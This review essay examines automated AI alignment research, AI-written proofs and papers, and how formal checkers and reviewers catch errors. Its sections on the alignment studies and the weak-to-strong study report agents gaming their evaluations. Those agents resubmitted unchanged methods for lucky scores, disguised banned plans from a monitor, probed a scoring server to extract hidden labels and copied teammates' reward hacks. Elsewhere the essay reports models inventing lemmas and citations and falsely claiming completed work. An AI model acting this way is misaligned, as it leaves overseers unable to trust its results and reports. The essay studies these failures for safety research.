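In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior in small open models. These include deception (stating something the model knows to be false), sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken belief), hallucination, power seeking, reward hacking and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's refusals).

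All ten failures already have public benchmarks, which serve as alignment proxies, or measurable stand-ins for whether a model is aligned. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose the tasks partly for this reason and partly because a shortage of researchers' time holds up progress on them. They also thought this work was comparatively safe to automate. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) had warned that an agent's errors can go unnoticed where human judgment is flawed, but here a benchmark determines whether a method works.

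For each failure, four agents first survey the literature. Five others then work in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each picks a method, writes a short paper describing it, trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and sends the trained model to a separate evaluator. The scores go on a shared leaderboard, and the agents can read and extend one another's code.

Some of these rules would have prevented faults auditors found in The AI Scientist and similar systems. The agent writes its paper before any results exist, and the evaluator supplies the score, so there is no results section to fill with invented numbers. Before training starts, one AI monitor checks the code for banned shortcuts, such as training on benchmark data or copying a stronger model's answers. Another compares the code with the paper and rejects the method if they differ materially. Such differences made up most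 of the fabrication FabScore found.

The agents try to raise a score based on three to five benchmarks per failure. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculates how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the training has closed. If a model gave honest answers 40% of the time before training and 70% after, the method closed 30 of the 60 missing points, or 0.5. The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions. Two benchmarks at 0.8 and 0.2 give √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4, while their ordinary average is 0.5. A method gets zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so it is hard to score well by exploiting a single benchmark. The evaluator also disqualifies any method that clearly damages the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

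The agents improved the score for all ten failures. For each failure, the model trained with the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The researchers then used those results to choose one of the leading methods for each failure and tested it with Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor tries to provoke bad behavior over a conversation of up to five turns. The trained models did better than the original for almost every failure and conversation length. The Petri result is the best evidence that the improvement is real, because nobody had used Petri to choose the methods. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

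The complete system only partly solved the failures, closing 23% and 29% of the gap in two comparisons on sycophancy. The gains also did not generalize when the agents optimized only one benchmark. Even scores on several benchmarks can be misleading. In an extra run on sycophancy, the researchers accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel, and the winning method scored at least as well as before on the benchmarks but worse in the Petri audit.

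### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also collected 30 ideas from 28 people, covering seven of the ten failures. All 28 had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea, and the team then implemented each idea and scored it the same way as the agents' methods. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

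The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results and could not revise them, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge both problems and do not treat the comparison as direct.

They also tested whether agents do better when a human sets their initial direction. In 30 runs, the agents started from one of the human ideas and could abandon it later. In another 30, they chose their own direction. Both groups reached similar scores, so a human-chosen starting point seems to add little when an agent can find out within an hour or so whether an idea works. This does not show that human ideas are useless, since the agents in both groups had read the same published research.

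The agents' own ideas were mostly conventional. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which builds on a published approach. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, a standard technique that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The agents' main advantage was probably that they could try many variations, at about $4 per agent-hour in model fees, compared with the human researchers' pay of $150 an hour.

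Another experiment was closer to how an AI company might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet used only about 2,400 training examples. But in this experiment Sonnet was trying to raise the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test.

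### Lottery tickets and disguised data

An AI monitor read the record of every attempt afterwards and flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping that random variation would give it a higher score. One agent reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". The agents that Owen and Bye tested had done much the same. In ten cases the agent built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer. Some attempts involved more than one of these.

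Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. None is among the methods the paper reports. But the 2.4% includes only the cheating the monitor caught. Chen, Wen and Kirchner say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a model more intent on high scores might tamper with the scoring or cherry-pick its runs.

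Their method also cannot address a failure that nobody has yet identified, because the agents would have no benchmark to improve on. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and testing for those would take far longer than a 30-minute training run. The researchers also did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a commercial model might well receive.

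### Performance gap recovered

Earlier in 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents an open research problem in which the correct answers were known but hidden. The problem imitates a situation people may one day face, supervising AI systems more capable than they are. A small language model, the teacher, labels training examples for a larger one, the student, and makes many mistakes. The agents must find a way to train the student to be much better than its teacher. In the main version, each label indicates which of two chatbot replies is better.

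The measure of success is performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the student reaches if it trains on the correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that trains on the teacher's labels and reaches 75% has recovered 15 of the 20 points between the teacher's score and the ceiling, so its PGR is 0.75. A student no better than its teacher has a PGR of 0.

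Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000. With the illustrative figures above, the student would score 64.6% at the humans' PGR and 79.4% at the agents'.

Nine agents did much better when each began with a different, loosely described research direction. Without different starting directions, they soon converged on a few approaches, such as training the student on its own predictions.

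One of the agents' methods, which had a PGR of 0.78, corrects the teacher's labels by combining them with the student's own estimates. Suppose the untrained student puts the chance that reply A is better at 70%, but the teacher labels B as better, and in cases like this the teacher is right 60% of the time. The weight for A is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 and the weight for B is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The chance that A is better is therefore 0.28/0.46, or about 61%, and the student trains on that figure instead of the teacher's label. The method then uses the improved student's estimates to correct the labels again.

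### Shortcuts to a known answer

The agents never had direct access to the correct labels, but they could send predictions to a remote server as often as they liked and get back a PGR score. This let them extract some of the labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. They did this for the five test questions they were least sure about. They also trained with many random seeds, kept the best model, and used it to train the next generation.

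Wen and colleagues had set aside two other tasks, judging answers to mathematics problems and judging computer programs, because the agents kept finding ways to solve them without using the teacher. The most common answer to a mathematics problem is often the right one. For the programs, the agents wrote tests and ran the code. They also worked out which model had written each program and which models tended to be wrong.

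None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely tight, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Choosing methods by their test scores inflates those scores, so the 0.97 is probably somewhat too high. Lean does not have this weakness, because a valid proof is valid however many attempts the prover needed.

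Testing the methods on new tasks gives a better idea of their value. Wen and colleagues applied two of them to the mathematics and programming tasks, allowing changes only to the settings. The best method worked on both, while the other worked on mathematics but failed on programming because it relied on the student model's predictions before training, which were much less accurate there.

The team also tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. The model's own judgments of the replies were too weak to correct much. If the student gives A a 50% chance, the calculation above gives B a 60% chance, which is just the teacher's answer weighted by its usual reliability. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of eliciting the model's judgments was too crude, and that the method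 may still work at this scale.

The agents found methods that work beyond the data they were developed on, though not reliably. PGR is also limited as a measure, because calculating it requires the correct labels, which nobody will have for questions that people cannot answer.

### Judging research proposals

In both of these studies, people had already chosen the problem. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which AI safety projects are worth doing. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals, modeled on real ones from Anthropic's fellowship program. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four people scored each proposal separately, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

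The experts agreed surprisingly little. The table shows how often one researcher, choosing between two proposals for the same question, preferred the same one as the two researchers in the other discussion pair. Random choices would match about 50% of the time.

| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
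| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not raise agreement overall. Judgments were clearly better than chance only when researchers were strongly confident in them after talking, which happened in fewer than a fifth of the comparisons.

Transcripts of the discussions give some reasons. In 17% of cases one person had misread the proposal, in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work, and in 6% both found the text confusing. More time would probably fix many of these. But careful reading alone would not settle the 23% of cases in which the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalize, or the 21% in which they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently.

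To get usable labels, Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs where one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores agreed with the labels about 77% of the time, which is the benchmark's estimate of human performance. They also report 83% agreement for the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. Both figures measure expert performance on unusually clear cases.

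The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time. The other 18 scored within the range that guessing could produce. But if all 19 models had guessed on 92 pairs, the best would be expected to score almost 60%. There are some signs that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing, since its score rose from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, and no other model improved with more reasoning in both of the formats tested.

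Fable 5 also scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same setup, it got only about four of the other 18 pairs right. On those pairs, the models tended to prefer whichever proposal answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points. This looks like a specific bias that developers could reduce, but 18 pairs is a very small sample.

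Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this task, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the benchmark cannot reliably rank the models.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* pointed out that the comparison with humans was not quite even, because the researchers could discuss and revise their scores but the models could not. One author agreed that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another commenter estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that neither they nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion.

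### Choosing experiments and choosing projects

Models do much better at a different kind of research judgment, when someone else has chosen the problem and a score shows whether they are making progress. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight such AI research tasks. The model chooses experiments, a fixed coding agent runs them, and the model uses the results to plan the next ones. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt on each task, reaching the same score in about 43% of the computing time. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but even the low end favors the model. Baig and colleagues did not test Opus 5.5, but Opus 5 was close to chance on their benchmark.

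Feedback probably explains much of this difference. A model in TasteVal can start with a bad idea, see it fail and try another, as the agents in the two alignment studies did hundreds of times, whereas a model judging proposals gets one attempt and never learns whether it was right. A fixed score also makes cheating easier to recognize, because it comes with rules and with held-out tests that can expose an inflated result. But it doesn't prevent cheating, and agents in both alignment studies tried to cheat.

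The weak results on TASTE may partly reflect its labels, since experts often disagree. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoided expert ratings by giving models the research literature up to 2025 and comparing the models' proposals with work published in the same fields in 2026. The models matched the fields' broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. However, this comparison counts an excellent idea as a miss if nobody else pursued it.

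Nobody has carried out the proposals in TASTE to see which ones lead to good research, so when a model and a researcher disagree, the researcher may sometimes be wrong. The 92 pairs involve 50 proposals, modeled on human projects meant to take one or two people four months. Carrying out all 50 on that scale would take at least 17 years of one person's work, and someone would still have to judge the results.

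## What separates the two records, and how much of it is the checker

AI systems have produced wrong results in every field covered so far, and the cases differ mainly in how far those results got. Lean rejected invalid proofs before anyone had to read them. Without such a check, invented numbers and unsupported conclusions often reached a finished paper and stayed there until somebody compared the paper with the code or the logs.

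The last column of the table gives the cost of checking the result, which is often very different from the cost of producing it.

| Case | Who or what accepted it | Faults found | When | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis proof | Lean and independent kernels | None | Cleared in a day | Under half an hour of computing per independent kernel |
| Navier–Stokes proof | Lean, for the theorem only | Paper and Lean proof differ in at least two places | A month after release | Slow comparison by hand |
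| Yang–Mills proof | A computer check and five experts | Missing credit for human work | Within weeks | Five experts' time |
| Nine Erdős statements in Lean | Lean | No invalid proofs, but three of the seven problems not clearly settled | Within four months | A few hundred dollars per problem, including the search |
| 200 Erdős solutions in prose | An AI verifier | 137 invalid, 50 more on an unintended question | Mostly before publication | Weeks of work by a team of mathematicians |
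| Verified zlib | Lean | Two bugs, both outside the proofs | After release | 19 hours of automated attacks |
| Seven papers by The AI Scientist | Nobody (its own reviewer rejected all seven) | Wrong or invented numbers in four | When researchers examined the runs | Researchers' time |
| 27 accepted Agents4Science papers | AI reviewers and human experts | Fabrication in 16 | Months later | An AI agent reading and running the code |
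| Two papers by Opus agents | Nobody (the agents submitted despite bad reviews) | Conclusions that did not follow | At the first expert review | Two experts' time |
| Training methods by Sol and Fable 5 | A benchmark score | Lucky reruns, overstated write-ups | When staff read the transcripts | Staff time |
| Fixes for ten alignment failures | Benchmarks and AI monitors | Cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts | After the runs | An AI monitor reading every record |

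None of the faults in the Lean rows is a false step in an accepted proof. But those rows also differ from the others in field, model and type of question, so the table alone cannot show that Lean is the reason.

### The share of accepted results that are wrong

Suppose an AI system produces N candidate results, and a share q of them are correct. A reviewer or checker accepts a correct result with probability a and a wrong one with probability f. It then accepts qaN correct results and (1 − q)fN wrong ones, so the share of accepted results that are wrong is

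(1 − q)f ÷ ((1 − q)f + qa)

Suppose q = 63/200, the share of gradable prose solutions to Erdős problems that were technically correct, and a = 1, so that every correct result is accepted. A perfect checker has f = 0 and accepts no wrong results. For a fallible reviewer, take f = 0.86, because the AI reviewers at Agents4Science questioned only 13.8% of the fabricated claims that Chen and colleagues detected. Then 65% of accepted results are wrong, compared with 68.5% if every result were accepted.

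This isn't an estimate for any real field, because q comes from mathematics and f from machine-learning papers, and because a reviewer can question a claim without rejecting the paper.

AI reviewers may also have improved since then. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. With q and a as before, the formula gives:

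| Reviewer | f | Accepted results that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect checker | 0 | 0% |
| All of Litvak's systems together | 0.07 | 13% |
| Litvak's best system | 0.29 | 39% |
| Litvak's worst system | 0.70 | 60% |
| AI reviewers at Agents4Science | 0.86 | 65% |
| No review | 1 | 69% |

The 13% is probably too low. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and rejecting a paper whenever any one of several reviewers objects will produce more of them. If the combined systems also rejected half of the correct results, a would be 0.5 and the share would rise to 23%. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, made by deleting information from a paper, and Sol's unmentioned reruns were also an omission.

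Lean also rejects some good work, since a model may find a correct argument and fail to formalize it. But when f is 0, the formula gives 0 for any a and q, as long as the checker accepts something, so no wrong results get in even from a very unreliable model. The quality of what a fallible reviewer accepts depends heavily on q, and nobody knows q in advance for a new kind of problem.

### Twenty results in a row

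Small error rates become serious when results build on one another. If each of 20 results has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. At 1% per result, it is still about 18%.

Errors by one model are unlikely to be independent, because the same misunderstanding can affect several results. For a given error rate, this makes an error-free chain more likely, but a chain with any errors will tend to have more of them.

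The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extreme case. At 17 million lines, it would be nearly worthless without a checker. If one line in a million were wrong, it would contain about 17 errors on average, and the chance of having none would be less than one in 20 million.

Using AI models to judge each step adds errors of a different kind. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a system in which one model writes proofs and three others review them. In one run, the prover wrongly reported that it had solved the problem and that a known bound could be improved. Two reviewers judged the mathematics and rejected it. The third returned a software error, which the system also recorded as a rejection. This did no harm here, but a correct proof could have been rejected in the same way.

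### The same invention in Lean and in prose

The most direct evidence about the checker comes from AI systems that did the same wrong thing with and without one. Chaudhuri's team at Google DeepMind looked at some of the best failed attempts from its run on 353 Erdős statements. The agent often moved all the difficulty into one helper lemma, which restated the target in slightly different words, and put "sorry" where the proof should have been. Telling it not to do this didn't work. In several other attempts, the agent relied on lemmas that it described as established results in the literature, but people who looked for these results found that they didn't exist. Each invented lemma still had a "sorry" in place of a proof, so none of these attempts could count as a solution.

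A system writing in prose did much the same thing around the same time. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested four AI systems on ten research problems. On a problem in metric geometry, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to what it had to prove, then deduced the answer in a few trivial steps. It attributed the theorem to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem, but that paper contains no such statement.

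All three referees caught this, but they were specialists. In another of its solutions, ChatGPT cited a result about random processes as if it held everywhere. The result holds only almost everywhere, and the whole difficulty of the problem lay in that difference. The editors thought a non-expert would have trouble finding the error. Abouzaid and colleagues also report that the AI systems generally worked out routine steps in great detail and passed over the hardest ones, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments", much as a formal proof can hide the difficulty in a "sorry".

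Both studies used 2026 models on exact questions in research mathematics. Comparing them removes most of the differences, other than the checker, between the Lean proofs and the machine-learning papers, though it isn't a controlled experiment because the models and problems differ. The models invented results in both studies, so the checker evidently did not make them more honest, but it meant that nobody had to catch the invented results by reading.

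### Published proofs are survivors

Lean's record makes the systems behind it look better than they are because people mostly hear about the successes. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Terence Tao's complaint about AI results in mathematics: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Chaudhuri's agent settled nine Erdős statements but had 344 failures. It proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. In extra runs, GPT-6 Astra completed 172 attempts at 56 of the FrontierMath Erdős conjectures and settled none of them.

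These failures are important for estimating how often AI can solve an open problem. They don't explain why the accepted proofs are valid, because the checker rejects invalid ones. Paper-writing systems also fail often, but a failed experiment can still become a paper with a full results section.

Selection would better explain the difference between the two records if people had quietly discarded many invalid proofs that Lean had accepted. Lean has accepted a few invalid proofs, but those that exploited bugs in the summer and autumn of 2026, such as the bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture, became public as bug reports.

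### Newer models make fewer mistakes

The age of the models explains more. In the audit of 144 papers, The AI Scientist and MLR-Agent ran on models from 2024 and 2025, while FARS, from 2026, fabricated only 0.4% of its claims. AI-written mathematics in prose also improved during 2026. In February, publicly available models wrote confident proofs for all ten problems in First Proof's first round, but only two were correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. First Proof (2026) reports that by October, GPT-6 Astra had solved seven out of ten problems, and ProofCouncil, an academic system that makes many calls to Astra and other models, had solved nine. The problems and grading changed between rounds, so the scores are only roughly comparable.

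In the formula, keeping f at 0.86 and raising q from 0.315 to 0.7 lowers the share of accepted results that are wrong from 65% to 27%. Raising q to 0.9 lowers it to 9%. Better models could therefore remove most of this gap without any checker.

But not everyone will use the best model. In the October round, every submission from a system built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model released that summer, contained major errors. Fabrication rates can also differ widely between agents from the same period. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports rates of roughly a third for papers by Claude Code and under a tenth for papers by Codex. Codex often presented its papers as pilot studies, which reduced fabrication but left them with less evidence.

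FARS is also a poor test of model age alone, because its software checks the numbers in each draft against the saved results. It therefore has a partial checker, though a much looser one than Lean.

### Exact questions

Mathematics has exact questions, which might make AI systems more reliable whether or not a program checks the answers. First Proof is a good test of this because its questions are exact but its answers are in prose. Its results show that exact questions don't prevent wrong answers. According to the scores in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), the five systems in the October round gave 23 correct answers out of a possible 50. The other 27 include five problems that Siege, Anthropic's entry, declined to answer, which First Proof had encouraged by introducing negative marks for wrong answers. Of the five answers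 Siege did submit, three were correct.

An exact question makes a wrong answer easier to recognize. In the June round, the referees were usually unanimous when they recommended rejection. The safety researchers who judged research proposals for *TASTE* agreed with one another about half the time, no better than chance. Some of the difference between the two records therefore comes from how exact the questions were. That effect is hard to separate from the checker's, because Lean can only check exact statements.

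Grading prose takes a lot of expert time, even when the questions are exact. In October, thirty experts met for two days to grade at most 45 submissions, or more than a day of expert time per submission. GPT-6 Astra's answers to all ten problems had cost $36.

### What counts as an error

The two records also define error differently. Lean rejects a proof that does not establish the formal statement, while FabScore, the tool behind the 144-paper audit, checks for numbers that contradict the code.

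If a result counts as correct only when it settles the intended question, Lean's record is no longer perfect. Three of the seven Erdős problems in the table were not clearly settled, though the paper from Chaudhuri's team labels the variants as such. By the same standard, 187 of the 200 graded prose solutions failed. The gap is still large, but smaller than a comparison of proof errors alone would suggest.

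Lean rejects anything without a complete proof. If the audit held the papers to that standard, every number that FabScore could not verify would count as a failure, and the failure rate would rise from 21% to 50%. But such a strict rule would also reject a lot of good work. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that traces numbers to their sources, and found that most of the claims it could not certify were traceable. In the formula, the rule lowers f but also a.

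### Errors in human papers

Human papers contain many errors too. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to search 2,500 published papers from the ICLR and NeurIPS conferences and the journal TMLR for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations. GPT-5 flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, most of them minor, and at least one in 99.2% of papers. It flagged potentially substantive mistakes, which could change a result or mislead readers, in 23.8% of the ICLR papers, 30.8% of the NeurIPS papers and 36.0% of the TMLR papers. One paper, for example, overstated the size of a dataset by a factor of 100.

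When people checked 316 of the flagged mistakes, they confirmed 263, or 83.2%. The tool missed 40% of the errors the researchers planted in a separate test, so the true average may well be higher than 4.66.

The 24–36% can't be compared directly with the 59% of accepted Agents4Science papers that contained fabrication, because GPT-5 read only the papers, while FabScore also read and ran the code. Chen and colleagues did not run FabScore on human-written papers, so there is no matching figure for how often human authors report numbers that contradict their own code. This is probably the biggest gap in the comparison. The audit counts a wrong formula in the code as fabrication, and human researchers surely make that mistake too.

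Fabrication seems to be much rarer in papers submitted by people. GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, reported 100 fabricated citations in about 51 of 4,841 accepted NeurIPS papers, or around 1% of the papers. AI writing tools probably produced many of these citations. But the count leaves out other kinds of fabrication, such as fabricated experiments, which are harder to find.

The human baseline makes AI-written papers look less unusual. It also strengthens the case for a checker, because expert reviewers had accepted all 2,500 papers in the GPT-5 study. More than half of the flagged mistakes were in formulas and derivations, where a formal proof would catch many of them.

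### Where the errors go

Lean's kernel checks only one step of the process, as Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out, so a result can still go wrong elsewhere. The remaining errors tend to be in the statement, in the prose around the proof, or in claims about the result's novelty and importance.

Chaudhuri's agent ran into the first of these with a problem from a well-known list by the mathematician Ben Green. The problem asks whether two families of functions are the same. The agent solved it for real-valued functions, but Green then explained that he had meant complex-valued ones, so the proof was valid but answered the wrong question. The team used numerical experiments to find a likely counterexample to the intended version, and the agent proved that it worked. In two Erdős problems, an ambiguity in the word "density" became clear only after the agent had proved an unintended version.

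Some statement errors are easy to guard against. Before the agent could attempt a conjecture about a number sequence, it had to prove that the formal definition gave the right first few terms. This check catches errors in the definition of the sequence, but not in the translation of the conjecture.

Checking a proof formally doesn't check the prose around it, as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper showed. A Lean proof also doesn't establish who deserves credit. In First Proof's June round, two solutions to one problem reused the arguments of an earlier paper by Richard Schwartz, down to the labels B, T, D and H, without citing it. The referees judged the mathematics sound. In October, reviewers found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions.

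Looser checkers leave more room for error. Meng and colleagues describe an agent whose task involved reordering the columns of a table. Its code used a different order for each block of rows, then gave the columns their original names so that the evaluation program would join the blocks without putting them back in order. A re-run reproduced the score of 0.697, but the code had exploited a gap between what the program tested and what the benchmark was meant to measure.

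### How much of the contrast is the checker

The checker explains nearly all of the difference in whether accepted arguments are valid. Models released at about the same time invented lemmas in both Lean and prose, but only the ones in prose needed an expert to catch them. Selection doesn't explain this difference, and neither does the exactness of the questions, because First Proof's questions were also exact.

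The checker explains less of the difference in fabricated numbers. Newer models and better record-keeping account for a good part of that difference, and the rate at which humans fabricate numbers is unknown. The lack of a checker like Lean also can't fully explain the unsupported conclusions in machine-learning papers, because many of those conclusions could not have been stated in Lean. Lean gives no advantage in novelty or importance.

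As models improve, a formal checker will prevent fewer errors per result, but long chains of results will still need one. ProofCouncil was right on nine of ten problems, the best score in First Proof's October round. At that rate, a chain of 20 independent results would have an 88% chance of containing at least one error.

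## What the record predicts for alignment research without a checker

A program can check some alignment research as strictly as Lean checks a mathematical proof. Other parts depend on judgment, including the most important decision, whether a new AI system is safe enough to release. The record therefore predicts different things for different kinds of alignment work.

| Kind of work | Example | What can check it | What the check leaves open |
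|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems and code | A proof about which hidden backdoors a defender can detect | Lean's kernel | Whether the definitions mean what people intended |
| Experiments with a fixed measure | Reducing sycophancy on public benchmarks | Scoring programs, held-out tests and logs | Whether the score reflects the behavior |
| Interpretation of experiments | Deciding what an honesty test implies about other situations | Expert readers and further experiments | Whether the experts are right |
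| Overall judgment of safety | Estimating the chance that the next model is dangerous | Only more judgment, until the model is in use | Nearly everything |

Few projects fit in only one row. Automated testing for bad behavior looks like an experiment with a fixed measure, but someone has to choose which behaviors to look for, build situations that might provoke them, and decide how to interpret ambiguous transcripts. A mistake in any of these choices affects the overall judgment.

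### The argument from the UK AI Security Institute

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute (May 2026), is mainly about the last two rows. It considers a developer who uses each generation of AI agents, alongside human researchers, to study the next generation. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is safe, which here means that it is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal). If the risk looks low enough, the developer deploys the new agent, which then helps to assess its successor.

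Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI agents could leave the developer confident in a dangerous system even if the agents doing the research are not scheming. That is worse than finding no solution, because a developer who knows that the research has failed can hold the system back.

The argument starts by distinguishing crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy tasks, which do not. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, anyone can tell whether a picture shows a bus, even though it is hard to define exactly what makes it show one. A hard-to-supervise fuzzy task is one on which human judgment is also systematically flawed.

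Bowkis and colleagues identify three such tasks in alignment research. The first is judging what measurements imply about a powerful AI. Researchers can't safely give it the chance to do serious harm and watch what happens, so they study alignment proxies instead, such as honesty tests or small models deliberately trained to misbehave. The second is combining many studies that share assumptions. The third is deciding which research to pursue.

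The next premise is that people make errors on these tasks without noticing, and that agents trained on human feedback will do the same. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed on little evidence that light traveled through an invisible ether.

Bowkis and colleagues then give five reasons why AI errors would be harder to spot than human ones:

- Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones that people miss.
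- Agents make mistakes that people would not expect. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file named "scheming_test.py", which could tip off the model under test.
- Agents share weights, training data and training methods, so their errors are more likely to coincide.
- Agents produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry, and connections between studies become harder to trace.
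- Some arguments about very capable systems may rely on concepts that people cannot follow.

The final premise is that alignment lacks safe feedback. Physicists abandoned the ether after experiments went against it, but an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to release a misaligned system before anyone finds the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must do these tasks reliably the first time, and that training them on human approval will not achieve this.

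### Which premises the cases support

The cases give some support to the premise about human judgment. In the TASTE study, safety researchers agreed about research proposals no more often than chance. But their disagreement does not show that their judgment is systematically flawed. If experts err at random, averaging many opinions can still give a good answer, but averaging does not correct an error they all share. Nobody can tell which kind of error the researchers made without carrying out the proposals.

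There is better evidence that proxies can mislead. When Chen, Wen and Kirchner accepted only novel methods for reducing sycophancy, the winning method did at least as well on the benchmarks as the previous winner but worse in a conversational audit. The audit is also a proxy, so this result does not show how either measure relates to what a model would do with real power.

Volume has the clearest support of the five reasons. OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in one day, and FARS wrote 166 papers in 417 hours. Few people could carefully read that much.

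The evidence for correlated errors is also good. In Yang and colleagues' tests, models from six developers responded to missing data in the same way, so the problem is not limited to copies of one model. Agents can also learn to cheat from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted then cheated themselves, although Claude Opus 5.5 never copied one. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent copying.

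The record on unfamiliar mistakes is mixed. In First Proof, ChatGPT cited a proposition that does not exist, which few mathematicians would do, but the referees caught it. Jr. AI Scientist misused batch statistics, a mistake that a graduate student could easily have made but that took specialist knowledge to spot.

No case directly tests whether training on human approval concentrates errors where people miss them. Jr. AI Scientist's invented ablations did raise its review scores, but the reviewers were AI models and the system was revising a draft, not undergoing training. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own figures on dishonesty in impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. These figures show that models misreport their work, but the testers could easily tell because they knew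 the tasks were impossible. A better experiment would count the errors that reviewers miss in a model's work before and after training on human approval.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis comes closest to being an argument that people cannot follow, and it had a kernel to check it. An equally long argument that an AI system is safe would probably have no such checker.

The cases do not test the premise about feedback, because their errors came to light, often within months, and did little harm. This is partly a selection effect, since an audit cannot include errors that nobody has found. The premise is also weaker for today's models than for future ones, because developers can learn from the misbehavior of a model too weak to do much damage. Bowkis and colleagues accept that researchers can test alignment methods on such models, but doubt that the methods will keep working on systems more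 capable than people.

### Ten studies that share an assumption

Correct studies can add up to a badly wrong assessment. Suppose a developer initially thinks that a new model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Ten studies then each produce a result that is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it is unsafe. If the studies are independent, each one doubles the odds of safety. The odds become 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1, and the probability that the model is unsafe falls to 1/1,025, or about 0.1%.

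Now suppose that all ten studies rely on the same assumption, and that after seeing the results there remains a 20% chance that it is false. If it is false, the studies are worthless and the risk is still 50%. The overall risk is

0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 50% ≈ 10%

This is about 100 times the first estimate, though nobody has misreported a number or made a mistake in any single experiment.

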